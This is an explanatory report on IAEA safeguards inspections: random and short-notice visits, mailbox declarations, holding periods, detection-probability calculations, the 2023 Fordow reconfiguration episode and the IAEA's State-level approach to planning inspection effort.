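| Interim effort a year | 154 person-days | About 20 person-days |
| Material checked | Whole plant | Randomly chosen area |
| Production during the visit | Stops | Continues |
| Full inventory check | Once a year | Once a year |

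Random visits alone could not meet the one-month goal. With ten independent random dates a year, the chance of at least one visit in a given month is only 58%, and each visit covers only part of the plant. Two other measures compensate for these limits.

The first is near-real-time accountancy, which means closing the material balance often, from the operator's running records, without emptying the plant. Inspectors had done this once a month during their visits. JAEA proposed sending them new accounting data about once a week, so they could check for missing material each time.

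The second measure is remote monitoring. When the plant's automatic crane moved a canister of plutonium powder in or out of storage, instruments measured the plutonium, sensors recorded the canister's direction, and a camera read its number. JAEA proposed extending this monitoring to the whole plant and sending the data to the inspectors' office. Inspectors could then compare the operator's weekly figures with independent measurements and use the random visits to check the material itself.

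Inspecting a working plant was the hardest part to plan, because JAEA had no experience of it. The draft procedure begins with notice at 8:30 a.m., half an hour before plutonium starts to move. The operator prints an itemized list within 20 minutes and marks the items due to go into production that day. The inspectors choose their sample by 9:00 and check the marked items first, so production can go on with little delay. If the sample includes material already inside a glove box (a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves), they place portable cameras around the box and measure the material when processing ends. They leave waste and any residues stuck inside the equipment for the yearly inventory check and the breaks between production runs.

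The IAEA randomly selects both the time and the place of each visit across the site. The places are "sectors", each containing one kind of material and possibly extending across several plants. For example, tanks of plutonium solution at the reprocessing plant and at the conversion plant can belong to the same sector. Grouping tanks this way makes it harder to pass an inspection by borrowing material from a neighboring plant. Instruments or resident inspectors check almost everything that moves between sectors.

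*The site approach*, by Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues, describes the scheme in use, which began as a three-year test. The IAEA planned an average of 30 to 36 random visits a year, with access to the chosen sector within about two hours of notice. Two hours is longer than the half-hour in the draft for the fuel plant, and could give an operator time to move a container. The paper doesn't give the odds of each sector being chosen. Equal odds would be hard to justify, since one sector might hold spent fuel and another separated plutonium.

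They report that national inspectors' person-days at the site fell by about 30% and suggest that the IAEA might achieve a similar reduction, because the two teams work together. The 30% reduction is far smaller than the 87% cut in interim effort planned for the fuel plant, but it covers the whole site, including the reprocessing plant, which kept its resident inspectors. They also warn that it would be hard to meet the timeliness goal or a set detection probability at a large plutonium plant with random visits alone. IAEA guidelines from 2002 listed purposes for unannounced and short-notice inspections, but reducing the checks on declared material was not among them.

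### The burden on operators

Operators had good reason to want fewer scheduled visits. At the Tokai fuel plant, they did more than two days of support work for every day an inspector spent there, and interim visits stopped production for 22 days a year. Nagatani and colleagues expected the plant to recover all 22 days, about a month of normal operation, by switching to random visits.

*Experience of Integrated Safeguards Approach for Large-scale Hot Cell Laboratory*, by Miyaji, Kawakami and colleagues, examines a laboratory at a second JAEA site, Oarai, where staff take apart used fuel behind thick shielding. Each scheduled inspection took the operator an average of 52 work-days, largely because staff had to bring radioactive material out of storage and set it up in front of the viewing windows. The three interim inspections and one inventory check each year took 208 work-days in total. Under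 the random scheme, the operator prepares only for the inventory check, but it also sends the IAEA a monthly schedule of its operations, which takes at least 24 work-days a year. This reduces the total to about 76 work-days a year.

Miyaji and colleagues expected inspection effort at this laboratory to rise from five person-days a year to six, because inspectors would also check fuel on its way to and from the neighboring reactor. They expected effort across the whole Oarai site to fall by about a third.

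The operator's figure doesn't include time on standby, which random visits require all year. Keeping half of one employee's time free for a possible visit would use up nearly all of the roughly 132 work-days the laboratory saves. Governments need staff on standby too. At Tokai, two national inspectors had to be on call in case the IAEA announced a visit.

JAEA's later account acknowledges the complaint that integrated safeguards reduced the IAEA's workload but did not ease the burden on operators as much as they had hoped. The designers responded mainly by letting production continue, checking urgent items first and dropping the preparation for interim visits. These measures make each visit less disruptive, but operators must still be ready every day.

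Japan accounts for more than 20% of all the IAEA's inspection person-days, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *保障措置実施に係る事業者連絡会* (2026), a briefing for operators. The IAEA plans to revise its State-level approach for the country and still regards more efficient inspection as a major task. Japan is also reviewing its domestic safeguards system, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's interim report, *国内保障措置制度のあり方に関する検討状況（中間報告）* (2026), lists the operators' role among the subjects under discussion, including how much of the cost they should bear.

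## Short-notice and unannounced inspections at fuel-cycle plants

A fuel assembly stays at a power reactor for years, so inspectors who skip one interim visit can still find it at the next. Material moves much faster through a fuel fabrication plant. Uranium arrives in cylinders, and workers turn it into powder, then pellets, rods and finally assemblies, which often leave for reactors within days. The yearly physical inventory verification covers only the material present at the time, so inspectors who come in September will not see a dummy assembly that the plant shipped in March.

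Official reports arrive too late to close this gap. A State has 30 days after the end of each month to report that month's stock changes, so an assembly finished on June 1 need not appear in a report until July 30. Interim visits on fixed dates cover all the material passing through the plant only if the operator keeps everything it has received or made since the last visit. With monthly visits, up to a month's stock would sit unused.

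The short notice random inspection was designed to cover the flow of nuclear material with less waiting. According to Eberhard and Kessler's *Short Notice Random Inspections* (1990), the idea came from the surprise visits the IAEA was already making to enrichment plants. They wrote when the agency's budget had stopped growing in real terms but its responsibilities were still growing.

### The mailbox and the holding period

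At a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel, the scheme works as follows:

1. Every day, the operator files a mailbox declaration that identifies each cylinder received and each assembly finished, with its uranium content. The operator cannot change an entry once it has filed it.
2. The operator keeps each item on site for an agreed holding period before using or shipping it.
3. The inspectorate draws its visiting dates at random and keeps them secret.
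4. On arrival, inspectors open the mailbox and list the items still within their holding period. They choose some at random, measure them and compare the results with the declaration.

Inspectors aim to draw a conclusion about items they never saw. In *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification*, Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues (1994) set much the same conditions for this as Hakkila and colleagues did for a sample of facilities. The holding period and the random dates give every item a chance of selection, and the operator must declare each item's contents through the mailbox before it knows which items inspectors will check.

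With the mailbox, an operator trying to hide four empty cylinders has to commit to a false entry while any cylinder might still be checked. Otherwise, it could wait to see which cylinders the inspectors picked and then write its records to match. Inspectors can put temporary seals on the selected items to prevent alterations before they measure them.

A mailbox declaration does not replace the State's official reports. The IAEA, the national authority and the operator agree on the declaration's contents case by case, and they can do so even in a State without an additional protocol in force.

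The choice of measurement depends on how much material might be missing. A scale or handheld radiation detector can show that a cylinder is empty or that an assembly contains no uranium. Detecting a small fraction missing from each of many containers requires precise laboratory analysis, which takes longer and costs more. Inspectors therefore check many items quickly and send samples from a few to the laboratory.

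### How a few visits cover a year

Suppose a plant finishes one assembly a day and holds each for 20 days, and inspectors come on ten independent random days a year. At each visit, they find 20 assemblies on hold. Any given assembly has a 43% chance of being there for at least one visit (1 − (1 − 20/365)¹⁰). More than half of the year's assemblies will never be available to an inspector, but the operator cannot know which ones when it files its declarations.

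Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, give a formula for the detection probability that Nishimura developed at a Japanese fuel company. If inspectors recognize every falsified item they measure, it simplifies to

P = 1 − (1 − (D/N) × (n/m))^(m × k)

where N is the number of items handled in a year, D the number falsified, m the number on hand at a visit, n the number measured at each visit and k the number of visits. With four dummies among 365 assemblies, measuring 6 of the 20 assemblies at each of ten visits gives a detection probability of 48%, for 60 measurements in all. If the plant could line up the whole year's output in one yard, inspectors would need 59 measurements to reach 50%. Spreading the checks over ten visits therefore loses very little.

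This result depends on the dummies being scattered through the year. A State could instead make all four on consecutive days, so that they enter and leave storage almost together. Even if inspectors measured seven assemblies at each visit, they would then have only about a 40% chance of catching at least one dummy, compared with 54% if the dummies were scattered. An inspectorate using the simple formula should allow for this possibility.

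The IAEA's glossary describes short notice random inspections as giving "100% verification coverage" of domestic transfers, which does not mean that inspectors measure every item. The IAEA's 2019 design guide for enrichment plants defines "coverage" as having all receipts and shipments available for verification, and sets a separate aim of verifying at least 20% of the flow. In the fuel plant example, ten visits with six checks each would verify about 16%.

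### Material lent between plants

Random visits also make it harder for a State to show inspectors the same material at two plants. Suppose plants A and B each have 100 identical assemblies on their books, and the State has secretly removed ten from A. If inspectors are due at A on Monday and at B on Thursday, the State can truck ten assemblies from B to A over the weekend and return them on Tuesday. Both plants then pass, although together they have only 190 assemblies.

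The traditional remedy is a simultaneous inspection. Inspectors visit both plants at the same time or within a short period, so the State has no time to truck assemblies between them. This requires several teams at once, and the IAEA has to include every plant that could lend the material. At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA accepts short-notice random inspections instead. When inspectors arrive at A without warning, the ten assemblies are still at B. If the State keeps them permanently at A, B is ten assemblies short whenever inspectors go there.

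The mailbox helps because plant A must have declared the borrowed assemblies before the visit, and inspectors can compare the assemblies' identification numbers with plant B's records. But the State could copy serial numbers, and the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants* (2017) lists altered serial numbers as a way to hide a removal. Inspectors therefore also measure assemblies and match shipping records with the receiving plant's records. The notice period must still be shorter than the time it takes to drive between the plants.

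### From a proposal in Ohio to a trial in South Carolina

The first full analysis, Gordon and Sanborn's 1984 paper *Approach to IAEA Material-Balance Verification with Intermittent Inspection*, worked out a scheme for the centrifuge enrichment plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. The plant was to send all its enriched and depleted uranium to American facilities outside IAEA safeguards, so inspectors could not check a cylinder after it left. However, the IAEA did not intend to keep inspectors at the plant all year. Gordon and Sanborn derived the probability that inspectors would detect the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, a significant quantity in low-enriched uranium, from the plant's feed, product or waste.

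In 1993, the IAEA tested the idea at Westinghouse's factory in Columbia, South Carolina, which made reactor fuel from uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment plants. Inspectors made eight unannounced visits from March to August. To keep the visits secret, most inspectors came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office, according to a second paper on the trial, *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (1995).

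The mailbox was a desktop computer that inspectors had sealed in an aluminum box. Plant staff could reach its floppy disk drive but not its keyboard. Each working day, staff submitted a disk of "births", "changes", "deaths" and "shipments". They recorded a birth when a cylinder arrived or an assembly was completed, and a death when workers connected the cylinder to the process or packed the assembly. The computer dated each entry itself. Staff also faxed the data to Vienna as a backup.

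This part of the trial went well. The mailbox recorded about 2,700 transactions involving roughly 1,000 assemblies. Staff made about 80% of the assembly entries within a day, and most of the rest after a weekend. Only about ten assemblies had a birth entry that arrived on the day of packing, when an inspector would have had almost no time to find them.

The surprise inspections each lasted two or three days. Plant staff took an average of 75 minutes to print the inventory list, and inspectors usually needed about three hours after arrival to identify the assemblies they wanted to measure. They sealed these assemblies and did most of the measurements on later days. Some mailbox entries disagreed with the lists or with the items on the floor because material was moving, the software had limitations, some items were out of reach, or somebody had entered the wrong data. Inspectors had to resolve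 these differences before they could treat a mismatch as suspicious.

The holding period caused more trouble. It was meant to be seven days until June and four days in July and August, but Westinghouse could not always wait that long. It packed about 40% of the assemblies within seven days, 20% within four days and 1.5% after a single day. Fishbone and colleagues point out that an inspectorate can use the actual holding times to calculate detection probabilities for future visits. An average would overstate the chance of detection if the operator can choose which assemblies leave early. With eight random visits in six months, an assembly available for seven days has about a 27% chance of being present for at least one, but an assembly available for one day has only a 4% chance. An operator with a dummy to hide would pack it on the first day, so the holding period has to be a firm minimum.

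The trial showed that the procedures were workable but did not test whether they would detect cheating. At an average visit, about 24 of the 160 assemblies in stock were still within the planned holding period. Inspectors gave about three assemblies a quick radiation check and about two others a more thorough measurement. Even if they never checked the same assembly twice, eight visits covered at most about 40 of the 1,000. If four of the 1,000 had been dummies, the chance of checking at least one would have been at most about 15%. Fishbone and colleagues argue that even a low probability improves on the same number of scheduled visits, because a fixed schedule can leave whole weeks of production with no chance of a check.

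### Trading visits for holding days

Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory applied the scheme to an enrichment plant with a yearly capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work, a measure of enrichment effort. The plant enriches natural uranium to 5%, which works out to about 0.4 tonnes of product a day. The team compared four combinations of visits and holding periods, each meant to give inspectors a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity within a year.

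| Visits a year | Holding period | Visits × holding days | Length of each visit | Chance that a cylinder is on site for a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 192 | 5 days | 42% |
| 10 | 20 days | 200 | 3 days | 43% |
| 14 | 14 days | 196 | 3 days | 42% |
| 18 | 11 days | 198 | 2 days | 42% |

The chances in the last column assume independent random dates and ignore the length of each visit. They barely differ between plans because the number of visits multiplied by the holding period in days is nearly 200 in every plan. If the holding period is halved, the inspectorate has to make about twice as many visits to keep the chance about the same.

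With fewer inspections, the plant has to hold material longer between visits. A 32-day holding period would leave about 13 tonnes of finished uranium on site, compared with 4.5 tonnes for an 11-day period. The plant would also have to hold incoming cylinders, and it would need space to store both apart from other stock. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 visits would be a reasonable compromise, because fewer would mean holding periods that operators would probably reject and more would mean too many trips for the IAEA.

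Under the scheduled system that the random plans would replace, inspectors made 11 interim visits and one full inventory check a year, and the operator held each cylinder for about 30 days. Twelve 30-day periods cover 360 days, so almost every cylinder was available at some visit. Under the random plans, each cylinder has a less than even chance of being available, and inspectors have to check a larger share of the cylinders they find. In return, the operator can ship its product sooner.

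Boyer and colleagues calculated the detection probability with Nishimura's method and also with Gordon and Sanborn's, which allows for cylinders falsified one after another:

P = G × (k × f / 365) × whole part of [(H + (D − 1) × f + d) / f + 1]

Here G is the chance that inspectors select a falsified cylinder if it is on site, k is the number of visits, f is the number of days needed to fill or empty one cylinder, H is the holding period, d is the length of a visit, and D is the number of falsified cylinders. The expression in square brackets is the period in which a visit could find a falsified cylinder, in units of f.

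If the plant fills a cylinder every four days and one falsified cylinder is enough for a significant quantity, the bracket for the plan with ten visits and a 20-day holding period comes to 6.75, which rounds down to 6. The detection probability is then G × (10 × 4 / 365) × 6, or 0.66 × G. To reach 50%, inspectors need a 76% chance of choosing the false cylinder (G), so they would have to check about three of every four cylinders on hand. Boyer and colleagues found that G mostly had to be between 60% and 80%. The random plans therefore need more quick measurements than the scheduled system, but about the same number of laboratory samples.

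### Two hours to the cascade halls

An operator can also misuse an enrichment plant without touching any declared material. Inside a centrifuge, uranium hexafluoride gas spins so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 tends toward the wall. Each machine separates uranium-238 from uranium-235 only a little, so operators pipe many machines together into a cascade. They feed in gas at one point and withdraw enriched product and depleted "tails" at others. With different piping or feed, the same machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can make highly enriched uranium.

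Inspectors therefore need to see the cascade halls. Operators and their governments have reason to keep them out, because centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and could help another State build its own plant. From November 1980 to March 1983, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project tried to reconcile these interests. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands), along with the IAEA and EURATOM.

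The result was limited frequency unannounced access, under which operators agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls within two hours of a request. Inspectors could make the request during an announced routine visit or arrive at the plant without warning on a random day. For a plant with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the project expected 4 to 12 inspections inside the halls and 12 to 15 visits for work outside them each year. The IAEA describes the method as one for plants with a declared enrichment of 5% or less.

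Once inside, inspectors look for extra places to feed or withdraw gas, undocumented pipes leaving the hall, and changes in how the machines are connected. They can take radiation readings on the pipes, check seals, and wipe surfaces for particles. None of this requires them to see inside a centrifuge. According to the IAEA, a plant can provide a fixed inspection route from which inspectors see the necessary pipes but not the sensitive equipment. The plant may use curtains or covers only if keeping inspectors out of a particular spot would not protect the secret well enough.

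The Model Additional Protocol includes a similar compromise, called managed access, for complementary access visits. A State can ask for arrangements that protect proliferation-sensitive or commercial information, or that meet safety and security requirements. These arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to provide credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For example, a State can cover a machine, but if the cover also hides a pipe that inspectors need to check, the State has to give them another way to check it.

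An operator could disconnect a cylinder and move it out of sight within two hours, but would probably need much longer to rearrange the pipes of a large cascade and remove every trace of highly enriched uranium. Two hours' notice is therefore suited to detecting the production of highly enriched uranium, which was the project's main concern.

The inspection frequency is harder to defend. The goal for highly enriched uranium is to detect misuse within one month, with high confidence. If misuse leaves visible evidence for 30 days, even twelve independent random visits a year have only a 64% chance of catching it. Making one random visit in each calendar month would raise the chance to at least 73%, provided the State fixed the dates of the violation in advance. But a State that saw inspectors leave on the second of the month would know that it had four weeks until the next possible visit.

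Uranium particles left on surfaces can make evidence of misuse last longer, and the IAEA has taken wipe samples at centrifuge plants since 1996. If particles of highly enriched uranium remained for half a year, even four random visits would have a 94% chance of coming in time to collect some. But inspectors might not discover the misuse until months after production, so wipe samples are better for deterring misuse than for meeting a one-month detection deadline.

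### Production outside the declared accounts

The Hexapartite approach had no measure against an operator that used undeclared natural uranium to make extra low-enriched uranium. The material would never enter the accounts, so checking declared cylinders would not reveal it. Wipe samples would not help much either, because the particles would have the same enrichment as the declared product. According to Boyer and colleagues, inspectors visited centrifuge plants 17 to 21 times a year in 2006 but could not detect this.

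They proposed extending the mailbox to the stations where workers connect cylinders to the cascades. The operator would declare each cylinder's identity, weight, enrichment and station, and when workers connected and disconnected it. Inspectors would arrive on random days and look for cylinders the operator had not declared. Cameras would watch the stations during the two hours between the announcement and the inspectors' entry, to catch anyone removing a cylinder.

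In their example, the operator secretly uses 20% of the plant's capacity and makes 4.08 kilograms of undeclared uranium-235 a day. A significant quantity takes 75 / 4.08 = 18.4 days, which they round up to 19. They assume that the operator will not take this risk during the yearly inventory check, which lasts 14 days, so 351 days remain. If undeclared cylinders are visible on 19 of those days and inspectors make r random visits, the chance of finding them is

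P = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

At least 13 visits are needed to pass 50%, since 12 give 48.7% and 13 give 51.5%. Reaching 90% would take 42. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize an undeclared cylinder whenever one is connected, and that the operator cannot tell when the year's last visit has taken place.

The same formula shows how much depends on the speed of production:

| Share of capacity used secretly | Days needed for a significant quantity | Visits for a 50% chance |
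|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 7 |
| 20% | 19 | 13 |
| 40% | 10 | 24 |
| 100% | 4 | 61 |

An operator that carries out undeclared production faster is less likely to meet an inspector, but it has to hide the use of more capacity. Its declared output would fall noticeably unless the plant were much larger than it had admitted. Boyer and colleagues thought it unlikely that an operator would devote the entire plant to undeclared production.

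Holding periods cannot replace visits here, because an operator will not keep an undeclared cylinder on site for inspectors to find. In the 20% example, the plan with 6 visits and a 32-day holding period has a 28% chance of finding the secret production. The chance is 43% with 10 visits, 54% with 14 and 63% with 18. By contrast, all four plans are about equally good at catching falsified entries for declared cylinders. Boyer and colleagues recommended 14 visits in addition to the yearly inventory check. Combining these with inspectors' access to the cascade halls would reduce the total number of trips to 15.

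### Fordow, January 2023

A surprise inspection at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant shows what inspectors can find on such visits and how a State can time its actions around them. The plant had two linked cascades, each with 166 IR-6 centrifuges, which were enriching uranium from at most 5% to as much as 60%. Iran had described this arrangement to the IAEA in November 2022, and inspectors had checked it on November 22.

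On January 21, 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced and saw that the two cascades were connected in a substantially different way. The feed and the declared product had not changed. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023), Iran then told the agency that it had made the switch on January 16, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day. The IAEA wrote to Iran on January 23 that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of Iran's safeguards agreement. Two days later, Iran supplied an updated description of the plant, and inspectors checked it.

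Iran publicly denied making an undeclared change. L'Orient Today's *Iran says UN watchdog inspector made centrifuge report error* (2023) quotes a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization as saying that an inspector had reported the change by mistake, that the inspector had realized this after hearing Iran's explanation, and that the matter was settled. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress* (2023) reports that the head of the atomic energy organization also blamed an inspector's mistake. Iran's foreign ministry maintained that the country's November declaration already covered every mode of enrichment at the plant, and that nothing that happened in January contradicted it.

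This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's account, in which Iran gave the date of the switch and then revised its declaration to include the new arrangement. If the November declaration had covered the arrangement, Iran would not have needed to revise it. Britain, France, Germany and the United States rejected as inadequate a somewhat different defense, that Iran had made the change in error, in a statement reported in World Nuclear News' *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations* (2023).

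The sequence resembles the model of a State that waits for inspectors to leave before it acts, although the timing alone does not prove that Iran meant to hide anything. The change went unseen for five days, until the next surprise visit. With monthly visits, it could have gone unseen for weeks. Inspectors also needed an exact description of the approved connections to recognize the change. If the declaration had been vague, they might have found nothing to object to.

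The IAEA decided in November 2022 to inspect Fordow more often and more thoroughly. In February 2023, Iran agreed to a 50% increase in inspections there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Increase Nuclear Transparency* (2023). If inspectors had usually visited every five days, they would then have visited about every three. The IAEA was also asking Iran to explain particles of uranium enriched to 84%, which Iran attributed to an unintended fluctuation. Inspections at Fordow continued until the military attacks of June 2025 interrupted them.

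### Current practice at the plants

The IAEA reported in 2017 that short-notice random inspections had become the typical way to verify receipts at plants that make fuel from natural or low-enriched uranium. The operator normally reports receipts and shipments on the day they occur and keeps incoming material for an agreed minimum time before using it. Inspectors pay closer attention to plants that handle plutonium or highly enriched uranium. They may check the inventory at these plants every month or, under some conditions, make random interim inspections several times a year.

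Practice varies more at centrifuge plants. In 2019 the IAEA described it as a yearly inventory check combined with monthly interim inspections, with random unannounced inspections several times a year, or with both. Inspectors also use their limited-frequency access to the cascade halls. The IAEA noted that random visits with a mailbox can meet the same verification requirements in fewer inspection days, as Boyer and colleagues had argued.

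The IAEA aims to verify at least 20% of the flow, which is a modest share when even one missing cylinder matters. A cylinder with 1.5 tonnes of uranium enriched to 5% contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. If an operator has emptied one such cylinder and inspectors measure a random fifth of them, they have a 20% chance of picking it. The IAEA can add visits to measure a larger share.

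Plants have also grown. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2016), Goldston, Walker and Glaser considered a plant with a yearly capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work, four times that of the plant in the 2006 calculation. They estimated that if the operator suitably reconfigured one 500-tonne unit, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium a month, or one in less than two days. Inspectors could therefore arrive too late even if they were guaranteed a visit every month.

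The IAEA uses instruments to monitor enrichment plants between visits. Some continuously measure the enrichment of uranium gas in the pipes, and inspectors carry portable versions for checks in the cascade halls. Cameras and electronic scales at the feed and withdrawal stations can record when workers connect a cylinder and how its weight changes. Continuous enrichment monitors do not suit every plant, partly because some of them need pipes of a minimum diameter. At Urenco's plant in Capenhurst, England, the continuous monitor had been removed by 2019 and the site was waiting for a replacement.

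Inspectors still have to calibrate these instruments, check their seals and confirm that the data are genuine. In 2017, the IAEA did not expect remote monitoring to reduce its visits to any declared nuclear facility below one a year.

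## The State-level concept and the division of effort between facilities

Before inspectors can pick reactors at random, the IAEA has to decide how many visits to make to a country's reactors in total, and how many to its fuel plant, research laboratory and waste store. Under the Safeguards Criteria, it used to decide this for each facility separately, regardless of what else the country could do with the material. The IAEA has acknowledged that the Criteria listed what inspectors should do but not what they should try to detect, so inspectors concentrated on completing the list.

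The IAEA calls its alternative the State-level concept. Under this concept, the IAEA considers all of a State's nuclear activities and capabilities together, within the limits of the State's safeguards agreement, and then divides its effort among them. The result is a State-level approach, an internal plan for that one State. A State evaluation group of IAEA specialists, led by the officer responsible for the country, writes the plan and evaluates everything the IAEA learns about the State during the year.

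### From objectives to a yearly plan

The group works through five steps:

1. It takes its generic objectives from the State's safeguards agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA aims to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and any undeclared material or activities in the State as a whole.
2. It carries out an acquisition path analysis, which sets out the technically plausible sequences of steps by which the State could obtain weapons-usable material.
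3. It sets a technical objective for each step, such as detecting undeclared reprocessing, and ranks these objectives by priority.
4. It chooses measures for each technical objective and gives them a frequency (for inspections, the number per year) and an intensity (how much inspectors do each time).
5. It writes the resulting inspections and office work into a yearly implementation plan.

The generic objectives are the same for every State with the same type of agreement. States first differ in the path analysis, because a State with one small research reactor has fewer ways to obtain plutonium than a State with twenty power reactors and a fuel laboratory. The analysis covers nuclear material, not the work of building a weapon. According to the IAEA, it also involves no judgment about whether the State intends to follow any path.

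A technical objective ranks higher if the State has the skills and plants to follow the path, if the material is close to weapons-usable, or if the same step appears on many paths. The group also considers how effectively the IAEA can detect the step. If the step is hard to detect, the objective could rank lower, because visits are wasted when inspectors have no realistic chance of noticing anything, or higher, because a State would prefer to take that step.

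Where possible, the group identifies more than one measure for each objective so that it can compare their costs. For example, a camera that transmits its recordings to Vienna might replace some visits to a fuel store. If a question or inconsistency arises during the year, the IAEA follows it up with the State, even if the plan did not provide for it.

### From spent fuel to plutonium metal

In one of the IAEA's examples, a State takes spent fuel from a declared reactor and separates the plutonium in a declared research reactor's hot cell, a heavily shielded room where staff handle radioactive material by remote control. The State then turns the plutonium into metal at an undeclared location.

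| Step | Technical objective | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the spent fuel | Detect diversion of fuel assemblies from declared reactors | Material accounting, inspections |
| Reprocessing it | Detect undeclared reprocessing in the declared hot cell | Checks of the building against its design information, inspections |
| Making plutonium metal | Detect undeclared conversion anywhere in the State | Open-source information, complementary access where the State has an additional protocol |

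Inspectors are best placed to detect the removal of the fuel, because they can count assemblies and check seals. At the hot cell, they compare the equipment with the design information. Reprocessing usually means dissolving fuel in acid and separating the plutonium chemically, so new tanks and pipes in a laboratory that only cuts up and examines fuel rods would need an explanation.

The conversion to metal is the hardest step to detect because it could take place in a workshop the IAEA doesn't know about. It also takes only one to three weeks by the IAEA's planning figures. The IAEA therefore has to rely mostly on detecting either the removal of the fuel or its reprocessing.

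Another of the IAEA's examples begins with uranium. The State diverts it from a conversion plant, secretly makes it into targets, irradiates the targets in a research reactor to produce plutonium, and reprocesses them. Both paths include undeclared reprocessing, and a made-up calculation shows why a shared step deserves more effort. Suppose that the IAEA has a 50% chance of detecting the removal of spent fuel, a 30% chance of detecting the reprocessing and a 10% chance of detecting the conversion to metal. If these chances are independent, the chance of detecting the spent-fuel path somewhere is

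1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 69%

Suppose also that the steps before reprocessing on the target path have a combined detection chance of only 20%. The chance of detecting that path is then 50%. The IAEA could raise the chance of detecting the spent-fuel path to 80% by improving its detection of fuel removal from 50% to 68%, but this would not help it detect the target path. If it instead improved its detection of reprocessing from 30% to 56%, it would reach the same 80% and also raise the chance of detecting the target path to 68%.

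The independence assumption probably overstates the chance of detecting a path, because a State careful enough to hide the missing fuel is likely to be good at hiding the chemistry too. The inputs are also much less certain than the detection probabilities for a vault of cans, which inspectors can calculate from the number of cans they measure. Nobody can calculate the chance of finding an unknown workshop that way.

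### How long each path would take

In 2014, the IAEA had State-level approaches for 53 States, all of them under integrated safeguards. By June 2024, it had approaches for 135 States with comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2024). Measured in significant quantities, these States held 97% of the nuclear material under safeguards in all States with such agreements. Of the 135, 69 had small quantities protocols, which simplify safeguards for States with little or no nuclear material, so the increase is less dramatic than it looks. The IAEA developed approaches for three more States in the following year, which would bring the total to 138.

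The early approaches mostly adapted the Safeguards Criteria to States with the broader conclusion. In 2019, the IAEA began a project to make the analysis more consistent, and in 2024 it completed a revised procedure for these States. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the main changes: a standard way to estimate how long each path would take, a detection goal for each path, performance targets for the individual steps, and software to apply the rules.

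To estimate times for undeclared facilities, the IAEA defined a model facility with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped to define it and to specify the equipment, industry and knowledge a State would need to build and run such a facility. For declared facilities, the IAEA uses their technical features to estimate how long misuse would take. It then classifies each path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).

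The size of a hot cell could decide which group a path belongs to. If spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, a cell that can process 10 kilograms of fuel a week yields 100 grams of plutonium a week and would produce a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, in 80 weeks, so the path could be near term. A cell that can process only 2 kilograms a week would need almost eight years, which makes the path long term unless the State can build something larger.

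Short paths and paths with sensitive material or processes get higher detection goals, and so receive more frequent and thorough checks. The group then sets a performance target for each step so that the steps together meet the goal for the path, much as in the calculation above. The IAEA's description includes no figures for the goals or targets and no formula for combining them.

The targets also depend on what the IAEA can do efficiently. When the group chooses inspections, it looks for visits that can serve several objectives at once and considers the distance between facilities. A small laboratory next to a fuel plant might get more attention than an identical one on the other side of the country because inspectors are often in the area. Random selection can then spread the planned visits over dates or similar facilities. The IAEA considers better randomization and advanced technology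 essential to making the method effective and efficient.

By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied the revised procedure to 45 States, all with the broader conclusion. The expected yearly number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, and rose slightly in a few. The IAEA notes that this was consistent with its need to stay within existing resources. This is reassuring for States that feared more inspections, but it remains unclear whether the IAEA based the effort on its detection goals or limited those goals to what its available staff could achieve.

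The revised procedure did not yet cover States without the broader conclusion. Under the 2014 plan, activities based on the Safeguards Criteria remain the main way of meeting the objectives at declared facilities in those States. The change could eventually affect many of these States. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports 75 States with the broader conclusion and 63 more with both agreements in force that the IAEA is still evaluating.

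### The six State-specific factors

The IAEA uses six factors to adapt its approach to a State, and it describes the list as exhaustive.

| Factor | What it concerns | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's conclusion about the State | Legal position | The broader conclusion allows integrated safeguards |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Capability | Skill in enrichment or reprocessing opens up or shortens some paths |
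| Technical capabilities of the national or regional accounting system | Capability | The IAEA can hold joint inspections or use national inspection data |
| The IAEA's ability to use certain measures in the State | Access | Inspectors can use remote monitoring or random visits only if the practical conditions exist |
| Cooperation between the State and the IAEA | Cooperation and access | Prompt reports and easy entry for inspectors can reduce the work needed |
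| The IAEA's experience in the State | Mainly access and working conditions | Power cuts or poor security can rule out a measure or delay a visit |

The two capability factors can have opposite effects on inspection effort. The IAEA needs to do more in a State that could build its own enrichment plant, because there are more paths to cover. A competent State accounting authority can save the IAEA work, although inspectors still have the right to make independent measurements. A State with a large nuclear industry may well have both capabilities.

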